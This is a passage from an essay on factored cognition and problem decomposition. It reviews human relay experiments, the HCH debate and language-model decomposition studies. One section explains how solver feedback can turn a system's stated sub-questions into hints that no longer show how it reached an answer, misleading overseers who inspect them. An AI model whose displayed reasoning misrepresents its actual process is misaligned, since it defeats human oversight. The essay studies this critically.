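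The longest relay had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours in total on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. They made a lot of progress, but one line of the program handled the first digit of each number wrongly, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. Nobody had enough time to both understand the whole program and find the fault. In another relay, 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by about one part in a hundred million, and the website rejected it.

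The players chose how to split the problem themselves, and some got better at it. They began tagging their notes so that later players could tell what to read or skip, and some spent their turns tidying up and writing a list of next steps. One player later described opening a ten-page document and needing the full ten minutes to read it. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a clear task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer can do without knowing what the primes are for.

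Someone in the relay found a good sub-question, the prime test, and a stranger could answer it. But the person who asks for a prime test has to understand the problem well enough to see that it needs one. On hard problems, many players ran out of time before reaching that point. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, heard from a participant that relays often ended when one person, usually the same one, ignored the notes and solved the problem in a single turn. Rohin Shah had predicted something similar before the relays began. Shah thought that one problem would take a relay at least 50 times as long as it would take one person, and that on an easier problem a fifth player might ignore the first four and solve it alone.

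The relay was a severe test because each player had very little time, but it was lenient in letting players read everything that earlier players had left. In a tree like HCH, the person testing for primes would see only that request. Ought later built software called Mosaic for experiments in which people worked on separate branches of a tree.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) then tried an easier task, in which participants had only to judge an argument, not find one. Ought's staff read film reviews by Roger Ebert and made a claim about each, such as that a film takes a progressive view of relations between men and women. They used only claims they could judge true or false with at least 90% confidence.

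A staff member then built a small tree of evidence for the claim, with several subclaims supported by short quotations from the review. Someone else who had read the review added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Each judge saw one step, such as a subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. The system accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

The analysis covers 49 reviews, with 24 true claims and 25 false ones. Participants made 2,722 judgments. Without any evidence they did no better than chance, so they weren't relying on what they already knew about the films. With the full trees, which had about four steps each, the best rule for combining judgments accepted 10 true claims and one false one. That made it right on 34 of the 49 (69%), compared with 25 for rejecting every claim.

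But the researchers chose that rule after seeing the results, and other rules did much worse. The best rule was very strict, rejecting a step if the judge who was nearly the harshest gave it less than a 23% chance of being true. Another reasonable rule, which used a less extreme judge and a 50% threshold, accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they rated most claims, including the false ones, as probably true.

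Requiring every step to pass also makes it hard for true claims to pass. If judges pass a sound step 85% of the time, independently, an argument with four sound steps passes about 52% of the time. Larger trees would need much more reliable judges, or a way to repair a step that fails. Ought also found no clear difference between the full trees and a simpler setup where judges saw the main claim with a few quotations. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think splitting the argument further improved the judgments.

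The mistakes resemble those in the fault-tree experiment. In 8 of the 9 cases where the system accepted a false claim, judges had overlooked missing evidence. One such claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film made political statements, that it criticised Chinese Communism, that its reception was political, and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. Together these seemed to support the claim, but the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The person arguing against the claim knew this but could not say so, because the rules allowed only quotations and no sentence in the review stated that the evidence was missing.

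Another false claim was that a film's activists were high-school students. The quotations seemed to support it by calling them "rich kids" and "brats". The full review made clear that they were immature adults, but the clues were scattered, such as a character having finished college. Ought describes cases where a claim seems more than 60% likely from a quotation alone and less than 10% likely from the whole review, yet no short passage can correct the impression.

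A similar problem arose with true claims. One review praised a film by describing a long series of indignities that its heroine suffers. The whole paragraph made the reviewer's approval obvious, but no single sentence expressed it, so there was no convincing quote to put in the tree. More levels might help, since a subclaim could discuss the combined effect of several passages, but somebody would still have to read the whole paragraph to know that the subclaim was worth making.

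In this experiment, the people who had read everything chose the decomposition, and they picked claims they thought would suit a small tree. The results would probably have been worse if strangers had chosen the subclaims from fragments of a review. So the study is mainly evidence about whether people can check steps, and it gives much less evidence about whether they can find them. The ability to check steps matters for debate and for any large search that depends on human checking.

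Ought had warned in an earlier survey of methods that the whole may go wrong even if every worker acts sensibly, because nobody sees the big picture. It suggested keeping every part of the tree open for revision. When someone changes an answer, the system marks the work that relied on it, and another worker checks whether that work still holds. Ought also suggested letting a worker inspect a record of the whole tree. Either method might have helped the 41 programmers find their faulty line. But a large tree is hard to understand in fifteen minutes, so inspecting it takes the same ability to divide up a problem that the inspection is meant to improve.

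### Harth's forecast

Harth (2020), in *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*, describes Ought's work as mainly empirical and the series of posts that follows as mathematical and theoretical. At the end of the series, Harth gave an 85% chance that Ought would fail to show something roughly equivalent to solving the hardest exercise in a textbook with a tree of people who are each unfamiliar with the subject and have at most 30 minutes. Harth allowed the richer version of HCH, in which people can consult the same copies again. Before writing the series, Harth would have put the chance of failure at 50 to 60%.

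This is a good test of who finds the sub-questions. A strong student who reaches the last exercise of a chapter has usually solved dozens of easier ones and learned from them which approaches tend to work. Strangers with half an hour each would have to replace that experience with written notes, and none of them would know the subject well enough to recognise a promising approach.

Ought never published such a demonstration. It turned from experiments with people to Elicit, a research assistant built on language models, which later became a separate company. Harth's forecast of failure therefore came true, but mostly because Ought stopped trying. Its relays and trees of film reviews involved nothing close to a hard textbook exercise.

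Even a determined attempt that failed would have been weaker evidence against factored cognition than it might seem. In the comments on the *Preface*, the newsletter writer who reviewed Harth's series agreed that a small number of people probably couldn't solve hard exercises this way without further tricks, and doubted that Ought had expected them to. From early on, Ought had discussed much larger trees, in which software would reuse earlier answers and propose some of the splits. On this account, Ought picked very hard tasks because success would have supported a case for safety, even though failure would not have refuted factored cognition.

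That is a fair defence of Ought, but the idea still has little support from experiments on people. Success at the textbook task would have been strong evidence that a tree can find its own sub-questions, so the lack of any such success should count a little against that idea. Nobody has shown that a tree of strangers can solve a problem that none of them could have solved with a few days to think. The four puzzles don't show this, because a good programmer could finish them in an afternoon.

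### Companies and copies

In a 2022 post, Wentworth argued that nobody should have needed the experiments, because anyone who has worked in a company knows how badly people split up intellectual work. He compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy. He called the post a deliberately uncharitable rant and said his considered view was kinder, but it makes a serious argument. Most people in real bureaucracies are decent and want to help, yet the bureaucracies still perform poorly because it is hard to coordinate people and to define where one person's task ends and another's begins.

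One of his examples is a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the business needs but not what the law allows, and the lawyer has the opposite problem. An owner who was also a lawyer would usually end up with a better contract. The same problem arises when a designer who can't program works with a programmer who doesn't understand the design. People have had good financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries, but no general solution has appeared. In the terms used here, neither person knows enough to see which questions the other should answer.

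An engineer who replied to the post gave a more detailed example from work on a device that used lasers. The engineer said a team of ten could design a better device than any member could alone, but only because they constantly explained things to each other and came to understand much of the same material. The engineer had worked on the algorithms, the laser specifications, the chips and the users' requirements without being the best at any of them. Sometimes the best way to fix a laser problem was to change the algorithm, and sometimes a chip problem went away once someone realised that the users needed something slightly different. The engineer expected that 100 people with a tenth of the time each would have failed completely, because the early division of tasks would have been wrong and nobody would have understood enough to correct it.

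Another reader objected that companies achieve things that individuals can't, and that successful companies tend to employ more people. Wentworth replied that a hundred people can do more than one because they work a hundred times as many hours. Factored cognition depends on whether they can still do more when nobody handles a large part of the problem. He accepted that production lines and competitive markets divide work very well. But a safety plan that relies on splitting problems has to split every sub-problem that comes up, including new ones, and a single sub-problem that people can't split without losing something important could ruin the result.

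A production line also shows the difference between using a decomposition and finding one. The worker who fits the doors needs to know very little about the car, but the engineers who designed the line had to understand the whole car, and they usually had earlier cars to learn from.

Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, didn't think these examples transferred so easily to HCH, because copies of one person would share the same aims. People in a company want different things, even when most of them mean well. Companies also have to limit staff because people are expensive, but an idealised tree can have any number of copies, including extra coordinators if coordination is scarce.

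Dai based the point about aims on economic theories of why firms exist. These theories attribute much of the waste in an economy to bargaining with people whose interests differ and checking what they do. If everyone had the same interests, most of that waste would disappear from the models, and it would be hard to explain why large hierarchical companies exist.

Wentworth answered that people who agree on the goal still need information from each other. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people, where most were trying to make the company succeed but still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant described a shared house during the pandemic, where the residents trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating which risks they could take. They eventually agreed to pay the house one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus, and the negotiations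 became much shorter. Before that, nobody had known how much a given risk mattered to everyone else, though nobody had been cheating.

Dai accepted this, but replied that gathering information is just more work, and the tree has free labour. He thought Wentworth still hadn't explained why shared aims and unlimited labour together would not be enough. Dai was also sceptical of HCH for several reasons, but thought Wentworth was too confident. Shah added that a company has to train every new employee in its procedures, while a system made from a single model could learn a sophisticated procedure once and use it everywhere. Wentworth found this the most convincing of the differences, and thought researchers should prioritise testing such procedures on people. When someone suggested devoting 99% of the tree's work to organising the other 1%, Wentworth replied that the tree would have to invent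 the organisation too, which looked about as hard as the original problem.

Dai's two differences do seem to weaken the comparison with companies. Much of what goes wrong in an office, such as a department hiding bad news to protect its budget, has no obvious counterpart among copies of one person. But shared aims don't help much when people fail to notice that something is missing. The participants in the fault-tree experiment weren't competing with anyone, and they still didn't notice that half of the problem was missing. Ought's judges overlooked the gap in the argument about the Chinese film, though they had no reason to.

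Extra labour might help if different people overlook different things. Ought's best rule used the verdict of almost the harshest judge of each step, so it made use of the judges' disagreement. Copies of one person who read the same notes will disagree less. If Hugh reads the supplier's quotation and doesn't think to ask whether the city could recall the microbe, a thousand copies of him reading it may not either. Giving each copy different notes, or a different past case to compare with the harbour, would make their mistakes less alike, and one of them might happen to get the file on the dam.

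## Experiments that separate splitting a problem from solving it in language models

Researchers can have one language model, the decomposer, write the sub-questions and another, the solver, answer them. They can then replace either model and keep the other, which isn't possible with people because nobody can change how a person splits problems without affecting the rest of that person's thinking.

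### Splits that the designers fixed

Early experiments did not use this freedom. When Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification, a hand-written program split every problem. A model learned to imitate the program, but it only had to learn one fixed procedure for each of the five tasks. The researchers said their experiments did not show whether a model could learn messy real-world decompositions. They also chose the training questions so that every sub-question the program might generate was reasonably common among them, which is possible only if the designer knows in advance which sub-questions will come up.

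In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied a similar method to whole novels. An algorithm cut each book into passages. A version of GPT-3 summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. In their general method, a model learns both to split a task into simpler ones and to complete it using their results. Since an algorithm can split a text, they trained the model only to write the summaries. People who had read the books gave more than 5% of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, but on average the summaries were much worse than human ones.

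Some mistakes came from the way the algorithm cut the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking her to dance, but the model was given only the passage and some earlier summaries, and its summary described a marriage proposal. In a detective story, a detail may become important only at the end. Signs of growing resentment between two characters may each be too small to get into any chapter summary, even if the resentment is a main theme of the book. The summaries also changed noticeably when the researchers moved the boundaries between passages at random. They thought a learned decomposition might fix some of these problems, though perhaps not the failure to pick up gradual resentment.

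### Supplying the right split

In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) left the splitting to the model. They gave a version of GPT-3 a prompt with a few worked examples of splitting, then had it list simpler sub-questions for a new problem and answer them in order.

Splitting a problem before solving it helped most when every problem in a set split the same way. One task was to join the last letters of a list of words, so that "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". The split always starts with the first word and adds one word at a time. Two examples were enough for a model to split lists of up to twelve words perfectly. On twelve-word lists, the model got 74% of answers right with this method, compared with 32% using an ordinary chain of thought.

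Each school maths problem has to be split up in its own way. On GSM8K, a standard set of such problems, a prompt with one two-step example raised accuracy only from 60.9% to 62.4%. Accuracy rose more, from 39.1% to 45.2%, on problems that take at least five steps.

Zhou and colleagues then wrote decompositions by hand for the maths problems that the model still got wrong, and the model could then solve almost all of them. So it could already do the steps but lacked a workable way to split the problems. In Harth's terms, the researchers had acted as its decomposition oracle. They did not find the result surprising, because a person who has broken a maths problem into parts they can handle has essentially solved it. That also makes the result hard to interpret, since whoever wrote the sub-questions had probably solved the problem first.

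The examples of splitting did not transfer well between subjects either, so each subject needed new ones. A prompt that taught the model to split maths problems was little help with "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", where it would be useful to ask when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented. But the model had seen only a handful of examples in its prompt and had not been trained to split problems.

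### Copying another model's sub-questions

In *Divide-or-Conquer?*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence that a model can learn to split problems by imitation. Their model imitated GPT-3.5 rather than a person. They gave GPT-3.5 thousands of questions and asked for up to three helpful sub-questions for each, without answers. They then trained Vicuna-13B, a much smaller open model, to produce the same sub-questions. For comparison, they trained another copy of Vicuna to imitate GPT-3.5's answers.

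The experiments used problems from GSM8K, DROP and Bamboogle. DROP tests facts and simple sums based on a passage of text, and its scoring allows partial credit. Bamboogle has 125 handmade questions, such as when the longest bridge in the world opened, and each requires combining two facts.

| Decomposer | Solver | GSM8K | DROP | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 | 54.4 |
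| Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | 62.9 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Vicuna trained to copy GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 55.2 | 52.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna | 28.1 | 21.3 | 32.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna trained to copy GPT-3.5 | 49.0 | 13.4 | 31.2 |

The trained copy broke down problems about as well as the original. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 67.0 with the copy's sub-questions and 65.1 with its own. When the copy did the answering instead, the score fell to 49.0.

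One DROP question is how many field goals two football teams kicked in the first half. Before training, Vicuna's sub-questions were about which teams had played, what they had scored, and who was ahead at the end. After training, its sub-questions were about how many field goals each team had kicked in the first half.

Wu and colleagues suggest that solving problems takes a lot of knowledge, while splitting them is a more abstract skill that a model can learn from a few demonstrations. They also think the skill is hard to acquire in the first place, and that large models probably get it from their vast training text. They compare this to physics, where discovering a law is much harder than learning it in class. This suggests that imitation may work when somebody has already discovered how to split a type of problem, but an unprecedented problem may require discovering a new way to split it.

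The table also shows that Vicuna had little left to learn about splitting these problems. As a decomposer, it scored 62.9 on GSM8K before any training, so imitation added only about 4 points. As a solver, it gained 21 points from imitation but still finished far behind, because it had started much lower.

On DROP, copying made the solver worse, partly because of how the researchers trained it. It had learned to write out answers to the sub-questions, and it sometimes gave one of these as its final answer. A version trained to give only final answers scored 53.2 on DROP, close to GPT-3.5's 55.7, but only 5.5 on GSM8K. So the study shows that a model can learn to split such problems by imitation, but it is weaker evidence that splitting is easier to copy than solving.

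### How new the test problems were

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the skill carried over to another set of problems, using a decomposer trained only on sub-questions that had led GPT-3.5 to the right answer. After training on GSM8K, the decomposer scored 51.1 on DROP, compared with 47.1 for Vicuna before training and 55.7 for GPT-3.5. After training on DROP, it scored 63.2 on GSM8K, barely above Vicuna's 62.9 before training.

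The copied solvers did far worse outside their own subject, scoring 8.0 on DROP and 11.3 on GSM8K. Copying a way of splitting problems did no harm on unfamiliar material, but it added little to what Vicuna could already do.

The choice of decomposer also mattered less when the solver was strong. On a sample of GSM8K problems, GPT-4 scored 88.5 with sub-questions written by Vicuna, 90.5 with those written by GPT-3.5, and 91.5 with those written by the trained copy.

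Most of the test problems were unprecedented only in the mildest sense, as new instances of a familiar kind. They had new numbers and stories but could usually be split in a familiar way. Bamboogle's questions come closer to requiring a new combination of known steps, because each one joins facts that people seldom ask about together. On Bamboogle, the trained decomposer beat the untrained one by only 3.2 points, or four questions out of 125.

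The decomposer also wrote all its sub-questions before the solver answered any of them. When Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 choose each question after seeing the previous answer, it scored slightly lower on GSM8K, 62.9 against 65.1, and processed more than twice as much text. Writing every question at the start works for a problem about field goals, because no answer is likely to change which other questions are needed. In the harbour case, the supplier's quotation shows that the microbe breeds, but a system that had already fixed its list of questions could not ask about recall.

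The researchers also chose the limit of three sub-questions. On a sample of DROP problems, GPT-3.5 scored 59.9 with that limit, 58.5 with a limit of two, 57.2 with a limit of four and 56.6 with no limit. Three may well be right for short questions about a passage, but in the harbour case, questions about price, effectiveness and permits would have used up all three.

### When copying the reference is not enough

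A decomposer that copies a demonstrator may propose sub-questions that its own solver can't answer. Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues studied this in *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026), using small models that write programs from examples of what the program should do.

In one task, the program has to turn the list 9, 1, 4, 0, 1 into 14, 4. It can do this by subtracting 2 from every number, keeping the positive results and doubling them. The decomposer predicts the list that the next step should produce, which here is 7, −1, 2, −2, −1. The solver then writes a line of code to produce that list. Each training task comes with a reference program, and the lists it produces along the way are the reference subgoals.

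Suppose a decomposer trained only by imitation predicts 7, 0, 2, 3, −1. Three of the five numbers match the reference, so the training penalty is small. But no single operation in the programming language can produce this list, because it would have to turn one 1 in its input into 0 and the other into −1. Another prediction might match fewer numbers and still lead the solver to the right code, but imitation training does not reward that.

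Zenkner and colleagues added feedback from the solver. They first trained a solver and froze it, then trained the decomposer as follows:

1. The decomposer produces its preferred subgoal, and another drawn at random from those it considers plausible.
2. The frozen solver receives each subgoal in turn, and the researchers measure how much probability it gives to the correct line of code.
3. If the random subgoal makes the correct code more likely than the preferred one does, training makes the decomposer more likely to propose it. If it makes the correct code less likely, training does the opposite.

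The decomposer also kept its ordinary imitation training throughout. The main tests used Deepcoder, a set of tasks on lists of whole numbers. Both systems below used the same solver and trained on programs of up to four steps.

| Deepcoder results (%) | Imitation only | Imitation and solver feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoals that match the reference | 79.2 | 31.7 |
| Steps where the solver writes the reference code | 73.0 | 87.2 |
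| Tasks solved, up to four steps | 66.5 | 73.6 |
| Tasks solved, five steps | 33.3 | 40.7 |

Feedback made the decomposer much less like the reference but more useful to the solver. It raised the number of tasks solved by about 11% for programs of familiar length and 22% for longer ones. The same pattern appeared in Lambdabeam, a richer version of the programming language. When the models trained on Lambdabeam were tested, without further training, on 129 puzzles from a study of how people learn rules, feedback raised the share solved from 33.0% to 42.3%. With Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model, feedback raised the number solved from 61 to 69 out of 200, but a gap that small in a single run could be luck.

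A control experiment suggests that the gains came from better choices of subgoal. In Robustfill, the program builds a string of text, and each step has to produce the next piece of it, so the order of the steps is fixed and the decomposer has no alternatives to choose between. Feedback made no difference on these tasks: both systems solved 94.1% of those of familiar length. If feedback had helped elsewhere only by adding training, it should have raised Robustfill scores too.

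When Zenkner and colleagues gave the solver the reference subgoals directly, it solved 94.7% of the shorter Deepcoder tasks and 79.8% of the five-step ones, far more than with either decomposer. Copying the reference subgoals perfectly would therefore have worked better than learning from feedback, but the decomposer copied them imperfectly. If each subgoal has an independent 79.2% chance of matching the reference, all four subgoals in a four-step program match only about 39% of the time. With feedback, the decomposer learned to depart from the reference in ways the solver could handle.

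But the reference subgoals weren't best for every task. In an average run of 2,000 tasks, the system with feedback solved about 63 that the same solver failed to solve when given them, and it almost always did so with a different program.

Training the solver on the reference subgoals mostly did not make up for a lack of feedback. An earlier system, ExeDec, combines an imitating decomposer with a solver trained on those subgoals. The other two systems use a solver trained on whole tasks so that it could respond sensibly to unusual subgoals. On Deepcoder programs of familiar length, ExeDec scored between the other two systems and did not differ significantly from either. On longer Deepcoder programs, and on Lambdabeam programs of both familiar and longer lengths, it solved fewer tasks than either.

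Training with feedback but without imitation failed. The share of subgoals that matched the reference fell to between 2% and 9% in training, and in a single test run the system solved fewer than 20% of the tasks. The decomposer had learned to produce odd subgoals from which the solver could still recover some of the correct code on training tasks, but this did not carry over to new tasks.

### What feedback does to human-like reasoning

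The drop in agreement from 79.2% to 31.7% is a serious problem for a system that is supposed to reason in human steps. It also limits what someone inspecting the steps can learn from them. On Deepcoder, the solver wrote the reference code 87.2% of the time, but only 31.7% of the subgoals matched the reference. Because running the reference code always produces the reference subgoal, the solver's code did not do what the subgoal said in at least 55% of steps. The method never checks the code against the subgoal, and the final program can still be right.

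Many subgoals had, in effect, become hints that worked on this particular solver. A harbour system that did the same might write "What do the skimming boats cost?" because those words happen to make its solver check whether the microbe breeds. Its recommendation might improve, but the list of questions would mislead a council about how the system reached it.

Checking the training problems might not reveal the change. Zenkner and colleagues report that when they combined imitation and feedback, 75 to 80% of subgoals matched the reference during training. If that figure is comparable with the 31.7% on test problems, the decomposer followed its demonstrator much less closely on new problems, where people would most want it to do so.

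The reference programs came from a computer, so the experiment does not show how far feedback would pull a system away from human sub-questions. In the ideal version of HCH, there would be less reason for Hugh's questions to differ from those the solver handles best, because Hugh both asks and answers them and has a fair idea of what he can do. A trained model standing in for Hugh may find some of his easy questions hard. Designers could then adjust his questions to suit the model, as Zenkner and colleagues did, or train the model to answer the questions he would ask. The second option seems safer, even if it solves fewer problems, because it keeps the questions readable. It also avoids giving the decomposer a score to maximise, which would bring back some of the dangers of searching for decompositions.

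Feedback also requires a known correct answer for comparison, which an unprecedented problem does not have. A system would have to learn from old problems, and what it learned might transfer to the new one, as it did to the 129 puzzles.

### Knowing when to restate a problem

A system might choose better if it had a record of which approaches had worked on which kinds of problem. In November 2026, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Same Task, Different Statement* with eight language models and problems from eight collections in maths, logic and programming. Before a model tried to solve a problem, another model rewrote it without changing its meaning or answer. Some rewrites listed intermediate subgoals, some stripped out incidental detail, and some recast the problem as another type of task, such as checking a claim.

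On average, the models solved 56.0% of the original problems. Picking the best version of each problem after seeing the results raised the figure to 83.6%. Part of that rise is luck, because more versions give more chances to succeed. For GPT-4o-mini, six attempts at the original wording raised the score from 43.7% to 54.8%, and free paraphrases raised it to 60.3%. A fixed set of the structured rewrites raised it to 76.0%, so the form of the rewrite seems to matter too.

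No single way of rewriting the problems suited every type. Listing subgoals raised scores by 16.7 percentage points on classification problems and 8.7 on search problems, while recasting the problems as another type of task lowered scores by about 24 points on both. In one case, GPT-4o-mini correctly answered a question about how an ordinary person would judge the cause of an event at work, but got it wrong when the question was recast as a policy evaluation.

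The researchers then had GPT-4o choose a rewrite for new problems before anyone knew the results. Given only the problem, it chose to rewrite about a fifth of them, and accuracy on those fell by 5.6 points. In another version, it also had a table of which rewrites had worked on which types of earlier problem, and it left a problem unchanged when unsure. Accuracy on the problems it rewrote then rose by 11.0 points. Random choices with the same mix of rewrites raised accuracy by only 0.8 points.

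This supports the idea that precedents can guide the choice of decomposition if they are at the right level of detail. "A search problem" is general enough to cover many earlier cases and specific enough to suggest what to do. But the test problems came from the same collections as the earlier ones, and the gain across all test problems, including those left alone, was only about 2 points. A new problem may also look like the wrong type, as the harbour decision looks like a purchase.

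### Rules that stop working

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) studies models that train on solutions built from their own answers to sub-questions. The researchers supply a way to split each hard problem. The model answers the parts, a rule combines the answers, and the model trains on the result until it can answer the whole problem directly. It then moves on to harder problems. This is close to iterated amplification, except that no human combines the answers.

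The method often worked. In one test, models that started with single rooms learned to find routes through grids of up to 13 connected rooms. But mistakes in the parts carried over into the training data. A model that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms ended with an average of 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that began with 79.9% ended with 19.4%.

Solving each part correctly did not always produce the right answer. One rule for adding long numbers is to cut them into blocks, add the blocks separately and write the results side by side. For 1133 + 2244, this correctly gives 33 and 77, or 3377. For 1160 + 2245, it gives 33 and 105, or 33105, but the answer is 3405. Both small sums are correct, but the rule fails whenever a digit has to carry from one block into the next.

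Shin and colleagues prove that the share of wrong combined answers is at most

ε + ξ,

where ε is the share with at least one wrong part and ξ is the share that the rule would get wrong even if every part were right. If ε is 5% and ξ is 10%, up to 15% of the combined answers can be wrong. Better answers to the parts can reduce ε to zero, but ξ remains until somebody changes the rule or stops using it where it fails.

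In the addition experiment, models improved at first and then got worse as they trained on incorrect sums. When the researchers removed every sum with a carry between blocks, the models kept improving, up to sums of 23-digit numbers. They could also solve test problems with carries between blocks, perhaps because they had learned to carry within blocks.

Throwing out bad examples did not always help. Another task was to find the longest run of a repeated symbol. The string 0111111200 has six 1s in a row, but cutting it into 01111 and 11200 leaves a longest run of only four. Removing such cases got rid of the wrong answers, but it also removed every example of a run that crosses the cut. When the longest run was three symbols longer than any run in either half, accuracy was close to zero.

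Models showed a similar gap when they wrote short chains of computer commands. Although they had practised every command on its own, their accuracy fell from 88% on chains made from commands that had also appeared in training chains to 46% on chains made entirely from commands that had appeared only on their own in training.

The researchers could remove the bad sums because they knew about carrying. Shin and colleagues leave open how a system could discover its own decompositions and check that they are valid. The harbour council's usual rule for purchases has a similar flaw. It works for boats, because a city can stop hiring them, but it fails for the microbe even when all three answers are correct. If the council has only bought things it could return, it can't tell from its records that the rule fails for the microbe.

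## Experiments on how finely to split a task

A sound rule for combining answers still passes on any mistakes in them, and a longer chain of steps has more chances for mistakes. But in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) got a small language model to complete more than a million steps without an error.

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). The model, GPT-4.1-mini, got roughly one move in a thousand wrong. If nothing corrected those errors, its chance of finishing would be less than one in 10⁴⁵⁵.

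### Voting on every step

Meyerson and colleagues split the task as finely as they could, with a separate call to the model for each move. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the last move and the current position of the discs. It returned one move and the new position, which the system passed to the next call.

They also made the model vote on each move. The system asks for the same move several times and stops when one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all the wrong answers are identical, which is the worst case for a vote. The right answer then wins with probability

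pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and k = 2, a wrong answer wins about once in a million steps, so a run of this length would probably still contain an error. With k = 3, that falls to about once in a billion steps, and the chance of any error in the run is about 0.1%. Each extra vote in the required lead makes errors about a thousand times rarer, so a task a thousand times longer needs a lead of only one more vote.

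Voting depends on the steps being small. Suppose a model gets 1% of moves wrong and each call produces 1,000 moves. Only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and the system would need an enormous number of calls before any answer was three votes ahead.

Finally, the system discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and asked again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. In one of them, the model incorrectly treated disc 2 as movable while disc 1 was on top of it. It found three legal moves where the strategy should leave only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of space.

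Such answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much. They mattered because confused answers to the same step are often wrong together, while the voting formula assumes independent errors. One move in the full run took 18 votes before the right answer won, because several answers mistook the bottom disc on a peg for the top one.

Running each step in a separate call also keeps a model from seeing its earlier errors, which can lead it to make more. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. In every turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of the runs. When the researchers put more errors into the record of earlier turns, models made more errors.

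Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem. One of them, GPT-5, could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. So stronger models may gain less from very small steps, as the formula for the best step size also predicted.

Meyerson and colleagues decided what counted as a step and put the strategy in every prompt. If the last move did not involve the smallest disc, the model had to move that disc one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move that did not involve the smallest disc. The model therefore applied a two-line rule a million times, much like Turing's clerk. Models often suggest this strategy when nobody supplies one, but the puzzle and its solution are well known.

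In a smaller experiment, the model also did the splitting. Some calls to the model proposed ways to break a multiplication into two simpler problems, and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers and about 95% of the pairs of six-digit numbers. This is some evidence that a model can choose its own steps, though people have been splitting up multiplications for centuries.

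### A few hard steps

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a much shorter puzzle on which this kind of splitting fails. In Checkers Jumping, n red pieces and n blue pieces face each other in a row with one empty cell between them. The two colours have to swap sides by sliding and jumping forwards, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 moves with 13 pieces of each colour.

In the Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini's errors were spread fairly evenly over the moves. In Checkers Jumping, the model got most moves right nearly every time but got a few wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on those few moves more likely. If 60% of answers contain the same mistake, the right answer wins the vote only 23% of the time when the winner needs a lead of three, and less than 2% of the time when it needs a lead of ten. When the wrong answer wins, the next call starts from a wrong position with no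 record of how it arose, so it can't recover.

On the hard steps, the model usually chose the right move but wrote down the new position wrongly, typically leaving out one piece from a long row of the same colour. Meyerson and colleagues had rejected any answer that did not list all 20 discs exactly once. A similar count of the pieces might have caught many of these errors, but Pushkin and Abbé tested voting without one, so their results may make the million-step method look weaker than it is.

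Their own remedy lets the model look a little way ahead:

1. The model predicts the next move several times, seeing only the current position. If all the predictions agree, the system accepts the move.
2. If they disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before it.
3. The system discards any sequence that contradicts a move it has already made. Each remaining sequence counts as one vote on the current move, and voting continues until one answer is three votes ahead.

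A hard step can become easier when the model starts from an earlier position. With 15 pieces of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right 50% of the time when it started at that step, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

The table gives the percentage of puzzles that o4-mini solved, out of 50 attempts at each size.

| Method | 11 of each colour (143 moves) | 12 (168 moves) | 13 (195 moves) |
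|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate steps with voting | 76 | 16 | 0 |
| LEAD | 100 | 56 | 76 |

At the largest puzzle size, success fell from 76% to 28% when the model could not look beyond the current move, and to zero when the system did not combine sequences from different starting positions. LEAD used about 7 million tokens per puzzle at this size, compared with 1.5 million for voting alone.

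LEAD looks more closely only when the first predictions disagree, so it misses a mistake that they all make. This happened with GPT-5.2 on puzzles with 17 pieces of each colour, where 17 predictions often agreed on a wrong answer. When Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of predictions to 70, LEAD solved 80% of the puzzles. They also found that different models had trouble with different steps, so using a second model might catch mistakes that the first one misses.

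The researchers supplied the winning strategy, as in the million-step study. LEAD helps a system carry out a plan, even if the plan leaves out an important question.

### Dividing the same work among more workers

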